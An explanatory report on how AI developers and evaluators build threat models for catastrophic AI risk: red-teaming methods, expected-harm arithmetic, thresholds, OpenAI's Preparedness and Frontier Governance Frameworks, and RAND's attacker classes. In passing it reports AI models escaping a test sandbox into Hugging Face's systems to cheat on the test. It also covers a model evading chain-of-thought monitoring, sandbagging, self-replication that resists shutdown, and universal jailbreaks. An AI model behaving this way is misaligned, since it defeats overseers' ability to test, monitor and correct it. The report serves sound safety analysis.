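# Threat models for catastrophic AI risk: how evaluators choose targets, weigh severity and incentives, and set goals for red teams

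## What a threat model is and what a red team does with it

A threat model is a structured account of how a particular harm could happen: who would cause it and why, what steps they would take, and how bad the outcome would be. The practice comes from computer security. Companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI models, and outside groups that test those models, now apply it to catastrophes such as an engineered epidemic or a cyberattack that cuts off a country's power. They use threat models to choose which abilities to test for, to give their red teams (people or AI systems that play the attacker) a specific target, and to decide in advance which protections to add if the test results are bad.

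Twelve companies had published safety policies for severe AI risks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation non-profit METR. The most common threat models in those policies are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

### Origins in computer security

Three older frameworks supply much of the vocabulary. STRIDE comes from Microsoft, where Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) told product teams in *The threats to our products* to check each design for six kinds of threat: spoofing (posing as another user), tampering with data, repudiation (being able to deny having done something), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (an ordinary user gaining an administrator's powers).

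The term "kill chain" comes from US military targeting. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, of the defence company Lockheed Martin, applied it to computer intrusions in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns* (2011). They divided an intrusion into seven steps, from scouting the victim to stealing the data, and argued that blocking any one step stops the whole attack.

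The US research organisation MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of what real intruders do. In *MITRE ATT&CK*, Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) explain its two main levels, tactics and techniques. Tactics are an intruder's short-term goals, such as keeping a foothold in a network, and techniques are the ways of reaching them. The first public version, in 2015, had 96 techniques under nine tactics.

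### What changes when the harm is a catastrophe

Kohnfelder and Garg wanted to protect the product, so they defined a threat as anything that could harm the system's own resources, such as its files or the data it sends and receives. Threat models for catastrophic AI risk aim to protect the public. Someone may use an AI product to hurt people who have never used it, even while the product works exactly as its makers intended.

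The AI system can also play three roles in a threat model. It may be the attacker's tool, as when a criminal has a chatbot write malicious code. It may be the target, as when a thief wants the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run a copy. MITRE keeps a separate catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems, and the research organisation RAND sorts people who might steal weights into five tiers, from amateurs to the best state agencies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes RAND's second tier as one skilled person with a few weeks and up to $10,000. Finally, the AI system may itself be the threat actor. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of their closed environment and into the systems of another AI company,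 Hugging Face, to get information that helped them cheat on the test.

One role can lead to another. A gang that steals a model's weights can retrain the model until it no longer refuses anything and then use it as a tool without being monitored.

The older frameworks work best when a person uses AI as a tool. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the designers of these frameworks had human attackers in mind and left no place for an AI system that attacks on its own. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the term "risk pathway modeling" because "threat modeling" implies an adversary, and some AI risks have no clear one. Developers mostly keep the older term and extend it to accidents and loss of control.

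Analysts compiled ATT&CK from past incidents, and Zhang argues that this makes it a poor guide to attackers who have not yet acted. There are no past AI-assisted pandemics to catalogue, so the threat modeller has to reason from what an attacker would need.

### The parts of a complete threat model

Published threat model templates differ in length. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) uses three parts, which are a threat actor, a way of doing harm, and a target. CSIS lists six things an evaluation should report, including the resources the actor already has, the bottleneck that the AI model weakens, and the physical obstacles that remain. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, adds that analysts should write down their assumptions and revise the whole threat model when new evidence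 comes in. Together, these recommendations yield nine fields.

Large-scale fraud is safe to use as an example. It is also realistic, since Meta lists widespread economic damage from long-running scams among the outcomes its policy aims to prevent. The details in the right-hand column are invented.

| Field | What goes in it | Example: large-scale fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who causes the harm | Ten people with experience of telephone scams and no programmer among them |
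| Motive | What they gain, set against cost and risk | Money, with little risk of arrest while the victims live abroad |
| Means | Skills, funds, equipment, time | $50,000, rented servers, bought lists of phone numbers, six months |
| Target | Who or what suffers | The savings of retired people in one country |
| Steps | The path from plan to harm | Find victims, win their trust over weeks of messages, propose an "investment", collect the money, launder it |
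| Bottleneck | The step that most attempts fail at or cannot afford | Winning trust, because one fluent and patient scammer can keep up only about twenty conversations |
| Harm | The size of the damage | $30 million a year from this group, and billions if hundreds of groups copy it |
| AI's contribution | What the model adds to a stated baseline | Thousands of conversations at once in the victim's own language, but no help with laundering |
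| Evidence that would change it | Findings that would make the analyst revise the model | Bank records showing that most scams fail at the transfer, however good the conversation was |

The bottleneck and the last row matter most. If the bank records do show that scams mostly fail at the transfer, then a chatbot that can win the trust of ten thousand pensioners adds much less risk than it seemed to, and money spent on stopping it from flirting would do more good at the banks. The Frontier Model Forum similarly advises developers to find the steps that hold back cyberattackers and focus safety work on keeping the model from making those steps easier. Google DeepMind has its own method for this, based on the resources each step requires from the attacker. A bottleneck can also move. Once conversation takes little effort, scammers may instead run short of bank accounts that can receive the money,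 and the analyst has to start again from there.

Developers are often vague about the actor and the means. Zhang proposes six attributes for describing them: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang reviewed the policies of twelve developers and found a few specific descriptions. The company Magic, for example, describes a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Other policies use "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without explanation, and those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no actor for either weapons or cyberattacks.

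An evaluator has to decide how many attempts at a task to allow the AI model, and can only guess at the right number unless the threat model specifies the attacker. Five attempts may be right for an attacker who is short of time and money, while a hundred may suit a patient, well-funded one. The choice can change the result, because the same AI model can fail a task when allowed five attempts and pass when allowed a hundred.

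A complete threat model is still too broad to test directly, so evaluators narrow it to threat scenarios, each a single path specific enough that they can test parts of it. The Frontier Model Forum suggests starting from the worst outcomes and from precedents such as NotPetya, a destructive cyberattack, and then writing out the actor, the weakness they exploit, the steps and the estimated damage. Analysts can also start with something a new model does well and ask who would want it. The Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* recommends doing both. That seems right, since the first approach tends to miss new kinds of attack and the second can become speculative.

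### Four kinds of test

*Safety case template for frontier AI* describes one way to turn threat scenarios into tests. The evaluator looks for the easiest scenarios, meaning those that demand the least ability, and replaces the illegal or dangerous parts with proxy tasks of similar difficulty. If the model cannot help with the easiest scenarios, it should not be able to help with harder ones either. This argument fails if the evaluator has missed an easier scenario.

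People often call all such testing "red teaming", but it takes at least four forms, and they answer different questions.

A **capability evaluation** tests whether the model can do the task. In the fraud case, an evaluator might check whether the model can keep up a false identity over three hundred messages. For cyberattacks, evaluators use capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string, and cyber ranges (simulated networks). The Frontier Model Forum's cyber report warns that a good puzzle score may come from solutions the model saw in training, and that ranges may contain no defenders.

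An **uplift study** tests whether a person does better with the model than without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines this as a comparison against a relevant baseline, such as internet access without AI. For fraud, one group of volunteers would run mock scams with the model and another with a search engine. The result depends a good deal on which step the researchers measure. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, with 153 participants, that found no significant effect on completing a multi-stage task. These findings are compatible because writing a protocol and carrying one out are different steps. An evaluator needs the threat model to determine which step is the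 bottleneck.

Red teaming a model aims to find the worst it can do in expert hands. Specialists probe it without a fixed list of questions, follow up whatever looks promising, and often work with the safeguards switched off. An early example is the biology project in Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). Biosecurity experts and company staff first defined which information would be dangerous, how an attacker would have to combine it, and how often the model would have to be right. The experts then spent more than 150 hours testing the model over six months and found that it sometimes produced accurate, detailed knowledge at an expert's level. Anthropic also found that changes in training reduced the harmful output and that filters made it harder for an attacker to collect the long series of correct answers needed to cause real harm.

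**Red teaming the safeguards** tests whether an attacker can get past the model's trained refusals, the classifiers (smaller programs that screen requests and answers) and the monitoring of accounts. The most valuable find is a universal jailbreak, a single trick that works on most harmful requests in a field. A chatbot that is bad at running a con is still bad at it after a jailbreak, so a successful attack matters little unless one of the other tests has shown a dangerous ability. If the model is capable, the safeguards may be the only thing stopping a scammer from using it.

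Developers therefore test a model before adding safeguards, to learn how capable it is at its most dangerous, and test it again after adding them and close to release. Even if all the results are good, the model may still be dangerous. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons that such tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

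### Expected harm

Analysts need a common measure to rank threats. They usually use expected harm, which is the probability of each possible outcome multiplied by the size of its harm, summed over all outcomes.

$$\text{expected harm} = p_1 h_1 + p_2 h_2 + \dots + p_n h_n$$

In the earlier fraud example, with made-up figures for one year, there is a 90% chance that AI-run scams cost the public $100 million, a 9% chance that they cost $2 billion, and a 1% chance that they cost $50 billion. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives $90 million, $180 million and $500 million, for a total expected harm of $770 million. Nearly two thirds of that total comes from the outcome with a 1% chance. A safeguard that halves the chance of that outcome, and makes the mildest outcome more likely by the same amount, saves about $250 million a year in expectation. One that halves the loss in the mildest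 outcome saves $45 million. This is the basic case for spending so much effort on rare disasters.

To find what an AI model adds, the analyst calculates the expected harm with and without the model and takes the difference. Researchers have done this in detail for AI-aided cyberattacks, estimating how many attackers there are, how often they try, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage follows. The arithmetic is easy, but the probabilities are hard to estimate, especially the small probabilities of very large harms, because there are few or no past cases to count. Changing such a probability from 1% to 2% would add about $500 million to the total above.

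### Four kinds of threshold

A developer also needs a threshold, a point set in advance beyond which a model gets closer scrutiny or stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on thresholds describes four ways to set one.

- A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. It is the easiest to measure, and up to now more computation has tended to mean more ability. But better algorithms can make a small model dangerous, and the rule also catches large models with only harmless skills, so the Forum sees it as a first filter at best.
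- A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated likelihood and size of harm, for instance in deaths or dollars. No other kind ties the decision so directly to what happens to people. Aviation regulators can set such limits because they have failure records and understand how aircraft fail, and for frontier AI nobody has the equivalent.
- A capability threshold is a particular ability that would be unacceptable without safeguards, such as giving clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen. Evaluators can test for it more easily than they can estimate risk, and it lies closer to the harm than compute does. It can miss how people will really use the system after release.
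- An outcome threshold starts from a list of intolerable results and the scenarios that lead to them, and the developer then assesses how far the model would make those scenarios possible. This copes better with abilities that serve both good and bad ends. The difficulty is in writing scenarios that are realistic and complete, and then testing them.

Capability thresholds are the most common kind. The Forum defends them as a workable compromise, and given the state of risk estimation, most developers probably had no better option. Their wording is a weakness, though, because many depend on whether a model gives an attacker "significant" or "meaningful" help, and the Forum concedes that each company must judge for itself what that means. Jackson and colleagues describe a model's abilities as sources of risk rather than risks in themselves, since the harm also depends on who uses them and how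 well the victims can defend themselves. On that view, the justification for a capability threshold depends on the threat model behind it. If the analyst has picked the wrong bottleneck, the threshold will be in the wrong place, however carefully evaluators measure the model's abilities.

In practice, many policies apply two tests in sequence. If a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer must add safeguards. The developer then judges whether the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with those safeguards in place, is low enough for release. That judgement needs a baseline, and the Forum describes two. A developer can compare the world with the model to the world at a fixed date, which is clear and consistent but may hold back a careful company while less careful ones carry on. Or it can count only the marginal risk, which is the risk its model adds to that from everything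 already available. The Forum warns that this second baseline can lead to "risk creep", in which each release adds only a little risk to what rivals have already released, so every developer can truthfully report a small increase while the total keeps rising.

### The threat modeler's job

OpenAI's job advertisement *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* gives an idea of the daily work on its team for extreme risks. The person hired will write and maintain threat models for every area of misuse, including biology, cyberattacks and the planning of physical attacks, as well as for loss of control and AI systems that improve themselves. The work includes forecasting, because a safeguard that takes a year to build won't be ready in time if the ability it guards against arrives in six months.

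Much of the remaining work is with other teams. The threat modeler checks with the evaluation staff that their tests cover the severe risks, and works with the heads of biology and cyber to estimate how much risk the planned safeguards would leave and to turn threat models into designs for better safeguards. According to the advertisement, the threat modeler should also be able to explain to colleagues why and when expensive protections are needed.

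## How OpenAI chooses which dangers to track, and what the law adds

A developer can't write a full threat model for every harm people might do with its products, so it needs a rule for choosing. OpenAI's policy on extreme risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets five criteria for choosing which dangers to track. If a danger meets all five, OpenAI commits to measuring it before each major release, and to holding back any model that becomes too capable in that area until safeguards are ready.

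The tests apply only to severe harms. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The first version, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, set the same financial threshold but referred only to "many individuals", without a number. The fraud gang in the earlier example falls far below the threshold. It takes $30 million a year, so more than 6,000 such gangs would be needed to do $200 billion of damage in a year. OpenAI set the threshold this high because it thinks the worst risks should get attention in proportion to their size, and it leaves smaller harms to its other safety work.

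### The five tests

OpenAI, which credits Meta's policy as a partial source for the tests, requires a danger to be:

- Plausible. Analysts can trace a causal path from frontier AI to a severe harm in this area.
- Measurable. Evaluators can build or borrow capability tests whose results closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe. At least one plausible threat model in the area ends in harm above the floor.
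- Net new. Without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the outcome with existing tools, at least not at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of actor. OpenAI's example of existing tools is those "available as of 2021".
- Instantaneous or irremediable. People feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

The criteria for plausibility and severity overlap, since both require a threat model and severity only adds how large the harm must be. The last criterion excludes harms that build up slowly enough for people to correct them. Measurability differs from the other criteria because it depends on how good the available tests are and has little to do with the danger itself.

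A danger that passes every test becomes a Tracked Category. The three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement (AI that speeds up AI research). A danger that fails a test but could still lead to severe harm can become a Research Category. OpenAI promises to develop threat models for these, work on ways to measure the abilities, and publish summaries where it can. The five Research Categories on the 2025 list are long-range autonomy (carrying out something like a cyberattack from start to finish without human direction), sandbagging (doing worse on safety tests than in real use), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. Research Categories have no thresholds, and a bad result in one mostly affects how OpenAI treats a model that has already crossed a threshold in a Tracked Category. For instance,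 if such a model can also undermine its safeguards, OpenAI has to show that the safeguards would hold anyway.

### Three dangers put through the tests

Biological weapons meet OpenAI's criteria for a danger worth tracking. The path to harm begins with a person who has some technical training and wants to make a known pathogen, and OpenAI divides the work into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Evaluators can test a model on each stage, for example on whether it can troubleshoot laboratory work or order materials over the internet. OpenAI estimates that a new agent as bad as those in Class A, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's class for the most dangerous pathogens, could kill millions. Novices could not make such an agent with the tools of 2021, and once an epidemic is spreading, it may be hard to reverse. OpenAI puts chemical weapons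 in the same category but considers them less severe, and it uses the biology tests as the indicator for both. This saves effort, though a model could presumably be better at chemistry than at virology.

Autonomous replication is only on the research list. OpenAI defines it as a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire the resources to maintain itself and grow, and commit crimes that together cause severe harm. In the first version of the framework, this was part of a tracked category called Model Autonomy. OpenAI split that category up in 2025, keeping self-improvement on the tracked list and moving the rest to the research list because it considered the threat models not yet mature. That description seems fair, since it is easy to imagine copies of a model renting servers with stolen money but much harder to say at which step most attempts would fail, or how the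 crimes would add up to thousands of deaths.

The definition also limits the category to harm that a model does without using abilities OpenAI tracks elsewhere. A self-copying model that sustains itself by hacking therefore falls under cybersecurity, and this category is left with fraud, extortion and similar crimes on an enormous scale. If a model turns out to be capable of autonomous replication, OpenAI says it would make that a Tracked Category, a response it gives for none of the other four.

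OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its framework but later dropped it. The company wrote that such risks do not fit its criteria, citing its definition of severe harm. It did not publish an assessment against each criterion, but the case for tracking persuasion has some fairly clear weak points. Although an influence campaign may swing an election, any path from there to thousands of deaths depends on the decisions of many other people. Organised propaganda also existed in 2021, so a claim that the danger is net new would have to rest on greater scale or lower cost. And people can sometimes expose a lie before it does much damage.

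### High and Critical

Each Tracked Category has two capability thresholds. A model at "High" significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. A model at "Critical" opens a new kind of route to severe harm, with no ready precedent. Cybersecurity has its own pair of thresholds, and OpenAI sets those for biology and self-improvement as follows.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What OpenAI must then do |
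|---|---|---|
| Biology, High | Help novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) to create known biological or chemical threats, to a meaningful degree beyond what the tools of 2021 allow | Bring security up to its High standard, and have safeguards against misuse at that standard before external release |
| Biology, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new Class A agent; or, connected to equipment, complete the whole engineering or synthesis of a regulated or new threat with no human involved | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security that would meet a Critical standard; also contribute to pandemic preparedness |
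| Self-improvement, High | Have the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Bring security up to its High standard |
| Self-improvement, Critical | Fully automate AI research, as shown by a superhuman research-scientist agent, or by a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | Halt further development on the same terms as for biology |

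To measure a model's capabilities, evaluators use a version that almost never refuses, give it the best supporting software they have, and treat the result as a lower bound on what an attacker could get the model to do. They start with automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed a capability threshold. If the results are unclear, OpenAI can order a "deep dive", such as expert red teaming or a study in a real laboratory. An internal Safety Advisory Group then recommends what to do, but the company's leadership makes the decision and may do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

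Before a model that reaches High in biology can be released, the group must be satisfied that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI accepts three kinds of argument: that attackers cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, that monitoring will catch them before they do too much harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. Red teams can attack each claim. For example, OpenAI suggests measuring how many accounts a red team can open undetected on a given budget.

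The High threshold for self-improvement requires better security against theft and tampering, but no new safeguards on what the model does inside the company. OpenAI treats this threshold as an early milestone, by which its investments in safety research and security should be well advanced. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, is the first model at High for self-improvement that the company has deployed externally. The model is also at High for biology. OpenAI went beyond the minimum with extra monitoring and alignment checks, but Mowshowitz doubts that these would be enough "if it mattered most".

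The Critical threshold for self-improvement has a timing problem. OpenAI gives four weeks per model generation as an example of the faster pace, which implies that equivalent progress took about 20 weeks in 2024. If the company waited for several months of evidence at that pace, which it calls the lagging indicator, it would have three or more new generations of models before it had to halt. It would therefore have to rely mostly on the leading indicator, a superhuman research agent, which is much less exact.

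### Why the baseline year matters

Whether a danger is "net new" depends on what attackers could already do, so the answer can change with the year the analyst uses as a baseline. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a novice has a 2% chance of getting through a difficult laboratory step with the tools of 2021, a 10% chance with everything freely available in 2026, and a 12% chance with a new model. The model makes success six times as likely as it was in 2021, but only 1.2 times as likely as it is in 2026 without the model, which most people would not call meaningful help.

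The choice of baseline year also changes how hard the effect is to detect. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of finding a real effect, an uplift study would need about 100 volunteers in each group to tell 2% from 12%, but nearly 4,000 in each to tell 10% from 12%. A company that used the later baseline could run an honest trial of ordinary size, fail to detect the effect, and release the model.

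These are good reasons to fix an early year, and a fixed year also prevents the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warns about. But the comparison gets more artificial each year, because nobody planning an attack in 2026 has only the tools of 2021. Under OpenAI's wording, a model can reach High in biology even if it is no more useful than one that anyone can download. Safeguards on that model would inconvenience honest biologists and keep very little from attackers. Evaluators would also find it increasingly hard to recreate the conditions of 2021 for a control group, because ordinary search engines now give AI-written answers.

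OpenAI uses 2021 as the baseline for deciding whether a model is at High in biology, but it takes current risk from other companies' models into account later, when the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. If a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own, provided it confirms the facts rigorously, admits the change publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a competitor had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium" risk. The conditions make the clause narrower than that report suggests. Still, a promise to be more protective than the least careful competitor guarantees little if that competitor has hardly any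 protections.

The baseline year for self-improvement is 2024, and changing it would also change the answer. Suppose that by 2026 AI assistance had cut the time for a generation of progress from 20 weeks to 10. A company that took four weeks per generation would be at Critical under the 2024 baseline, because four weeks is a fifth of 20, but under a 2026 baseline it would have to get down to two weeks.

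### Dangers that nobody can measure

The measurability test is the easiest of the five to object to. A danger may be plausible, enormous and irreversible, and still stay off the tracked list because nobody has a good way to test for it. Nuclear weapons are close to such a case. OpenAI moved the subject to the research list in 2025, explaining that nobody can fully study weapons development outside a classified setting. It also cited physical barriers, such as getting fissile material, so measurement was not the only consideration. Still, OpenAI's announcement of the new version, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes the Tracked Categories as areas with "mature evaluations", which suggests that the state of testing counted for a lot.

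The rule also gives developers a bad incentive, because a company that never pays for a good test of a danger never has to track it. OpenAI addresses this with its research list, where it commits to building the missing tests, but it has set no deadlines.

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 gives the objection some support, since the escaping models displayed the kind of long-range autonomy that OpenAI had left on the research list. The example is imperfect because OpenAI had already written in its cybersecurity threat model that a model with both hacking skill and long-range autonomy might get past sandboxing and monitoring, but it then underestimated the model's ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave this underestimate as the reason the company was not monitoring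 the model.

The argument for the rule is that a company can't be held to a threshold nobody can test. If OpenAI had promised to halt development once a model was "able to escape human control", with no agreed test, every release would start an argument about whether the model had reached that point. The people who wanted to release it would probably win most of these arguments, because they know the model best and have the most to gain. The company could also claim to have kept its promise without doing anything. If the test and score are fixed in advance, outsiders can at least see when the company has changed its mind.

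Developers can also treat a model as dangerous until they can rule the danger out. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document about its legal duties, OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated models as having crossed a threshold because it could not show that they hadn't, even without direct evidence of a crossing. Under its similar plan for handling sandbagging, evaluators may assume a cautious upper bound on what the model could do if it tried. With this approach, the developer bears the consequences of not knowing, but it requires a written threshold, even a rough one. OpenAI could have written a rough threshold for autonomous replication, which would probably have been better than none.

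### The dispute over persuasion

Besides the size of the harm, OpenAI's case for dropping persuasion is that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and it supports state laws and technical standards for labelling where content came from. Fortune reported that OpenAI would rely on its terms of service, which restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and on watching for violations after release. OpenAI has since added that monitoring after release deals with influence operations better than testing before it. This argument has some merit, because an influence campaign's success depends on its accounts, money and audience, and a laboratory test of how well a model argues measures none of these.

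However, terms of service only work against people the company catches. Once persuasion was outside the framework, no level of persuasive ability could require OpenAI to hold a model back. Persuasion also fails the fifth test less clearly than it seems to, because an election result usually stands even if investigators expose the deception a month later.

OpenAI was also more lenient with self-improvement. It justified tracking this danger as plausible, net new and "potentially irremediable", because a rapid acceleration in AI abilities could have severe, hard-to-predict consequences. This path to thousands of deaths is also indirect, because it runs through other dangers that faster research might bring. OpenAI accepted an indirect path for self-improvement but apparently not for persuasion. There may be a good reason for the difference, such as how bad the worst case could get, but OpenAI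 didn't give one.

The weaknesses in the threat model for persuasion seem to justify putting it on the research list, where OpenAI put nuclear weapons and autonomous replication when it could not test for them properly. They don't explain why the company removed persuasion entirely. European regulators reached a different conclusion, and their rules brought persuasion back into consideration.

### What the law adds

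Two sets of rules now apply to how OpenAI chooses which dangers to track. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to meet their binding duties under the EU AI Act. It names four systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Developers who follow it write scenarios for how each risk could arise and define risk tiers to judge how close a model is to posing it. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

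OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, is the company's public document on how it chooses which dangers to track and what the law adds. OpenAI (2026) wrote at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the new document applies parts of it to specific legal obligations.

The new framework has a much lower harm floor than the Preparedness Framework. In it, OpenAI states that the risks include those where a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. If "thousands" of victims means at least 2,000, and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, then the Preparedness Framework's floor is 40 times as high for people and 200 times as high for money. A poisoning that killed 200 people or a cyberattack that cost hospitals $5 billion would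 count under the new floor but not under the old one.

The words "single incident" limit this somewhat. Several hundred gangs running AI-assisted scams could together take billions of dollars a year, but a lawyer could argue that each scam is a separate incident. OpenAI's own floor doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident.

The two frameworks also cover different dangers.

| Danger | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
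|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Three tiers; the upper two repeat High and Critical almost word for word |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research | On the list with other weapons, but without tiers of their own |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Three tiers |
| Self-improvement | Tracked | Part of loss of control |
| Autonomy, replication, evading oversight | Research | Part of loss of control, with three tiers, mostly exploratory |
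| Persuasion | Removed | On the list as harmful manipulation, with no developed tiers |

Loss of control gains the most from this. OpenAI defines it as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and includes conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A model reaches the second tier when it does complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). A third-tier model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI's examples for that tier include acquiring resources and expanding "against active countermeasures", which is close to the autonomous replication OpenAI had left on the research list a year earlier.

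There is already some evidence about the second tier. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some of OpenAI's tests. That is well short of evading it "reliably", but because the tier is written down, the result can at least be compared with it.

The law has made OpenAI put persuasion back on a list of risks, but it has not yet produced a threshold. OpenAI defines manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations and election interference. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. Instead of setting tiers for manipulation, OpenAI describes its approach as "exploratory" and repeats its view that monitoring after release may work better than testing before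 it. This offers little evidence that persuasion is easier to measure than it was in 2025.

The legal framework includes duties that a company can't quietly drop. OpenAI may not deploy a model without further safeguards if the model's remaining risk is above the acceptable level. It must reassess the whole framework at least once a year and publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. For its most capable models covered by the EU AI Act, it must also decide every six months whether its published risk report needs an update.

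The Preparedness Framework is stricter than the legal framework in one respect, because it requires safeguards during development for any model at the Critical level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The legal framework mainly covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally. It covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

### The unfinished rewrite

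OpenAI's April 2025 tests may soon change. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. The announcement followed the Hugging Face breach and early signs that the forthcoming Astra model might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI wants the framework to bring together safeguards across training and deployment, and to better reflect what future models can do and where they run. Constantin describes this as a rewrite of a document that no longer fits the systems OpenAI is building.

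As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of its written policy. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, has the same three Tracked Categories and the same High and Critical levels. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published a day later, describes new procedures, including safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. OpenAI's practice has therefore changed before its written policy, and it is unclear whether OpenAI will keep the five tests or whether it will add autonomy to the tracked list.

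It is also unclear who would do the work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists.

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. The 2025 text was apparently still in force in November 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which it rates as Critical for cybersecurity.

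## The means and motives of attackers in RAND's ranking and the record of misuse

OpenAI's High and Critical ratings describe what a model can do. Whether anyone attacks with it also depends on incentive, which is what an attacker gains from an attack, set against its cost and risk. In the simplest version, a person attacks when

$$pG > C + qL$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $G$ is what success is worth to the attacker, $C$ is the cost of trying, $q$ is the chance of arrest and $L$ is what an arrest would cost.

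Suppose an extortionist is considering an attack on a small dental practice. In this invented example, a 10% chance of a $20,000 ransom makes the expected gain $2,000. The break-in takes $5,000 of a skilled hacker's time, and a 1% chance of arrest, which the extortionist counts as a $50,000 loss, adds another $500. The total cost is $5,500, so the practice isn't worth attacking. If AI agents can do the same work for $300, the total falls to $800 and the practice becomes a target, although its defences and savings haven't changed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes this effect in real attacks, where AI lowers the attacker's costs but leaves the payoffs much the same, making marginal targets worth attacking.

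Attackers also compare tools, and sensible ones choose whichever will achieve their goal with the least effort and expense. Someone who wants to terrorise a town and already owns a rifle has little reason to spend two years learning virology. An analyst therefore has to compare an AI-aided attack with the attacker's other methods, as well as with no attack.

The value of $G$ and the choice of target both depend on the attacker's motive. Criminals who want money look for customer databases and victims who can pay. Spies want particular secrets, so they target ministries and arms makers and try to go unnoticed. People with a political or religious cause often want to gain publicity or harm their opponents, and may accept a financial loss to do so. Those who want mass killing target crowds or whole populations, and they are the only group whose goals an uncontrollable epidemic would clearly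 serve. By contrast, an extortionist needs working banks, and a militia that hopes to govern a region needs people to survive there.

### RAND's five classes of attacker

The best-known ranking of attackers by their means comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which sets out what AI companies would need to do to stop thieves from copying their models. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 methods of attack, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. It sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC) by the resources behind a single operation, and defined a security level (SL) to match each class.

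| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers | What the matching level should stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security skills, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1: amateur attempts |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual hackers | SL2: most opportunistic attacks by professionals |
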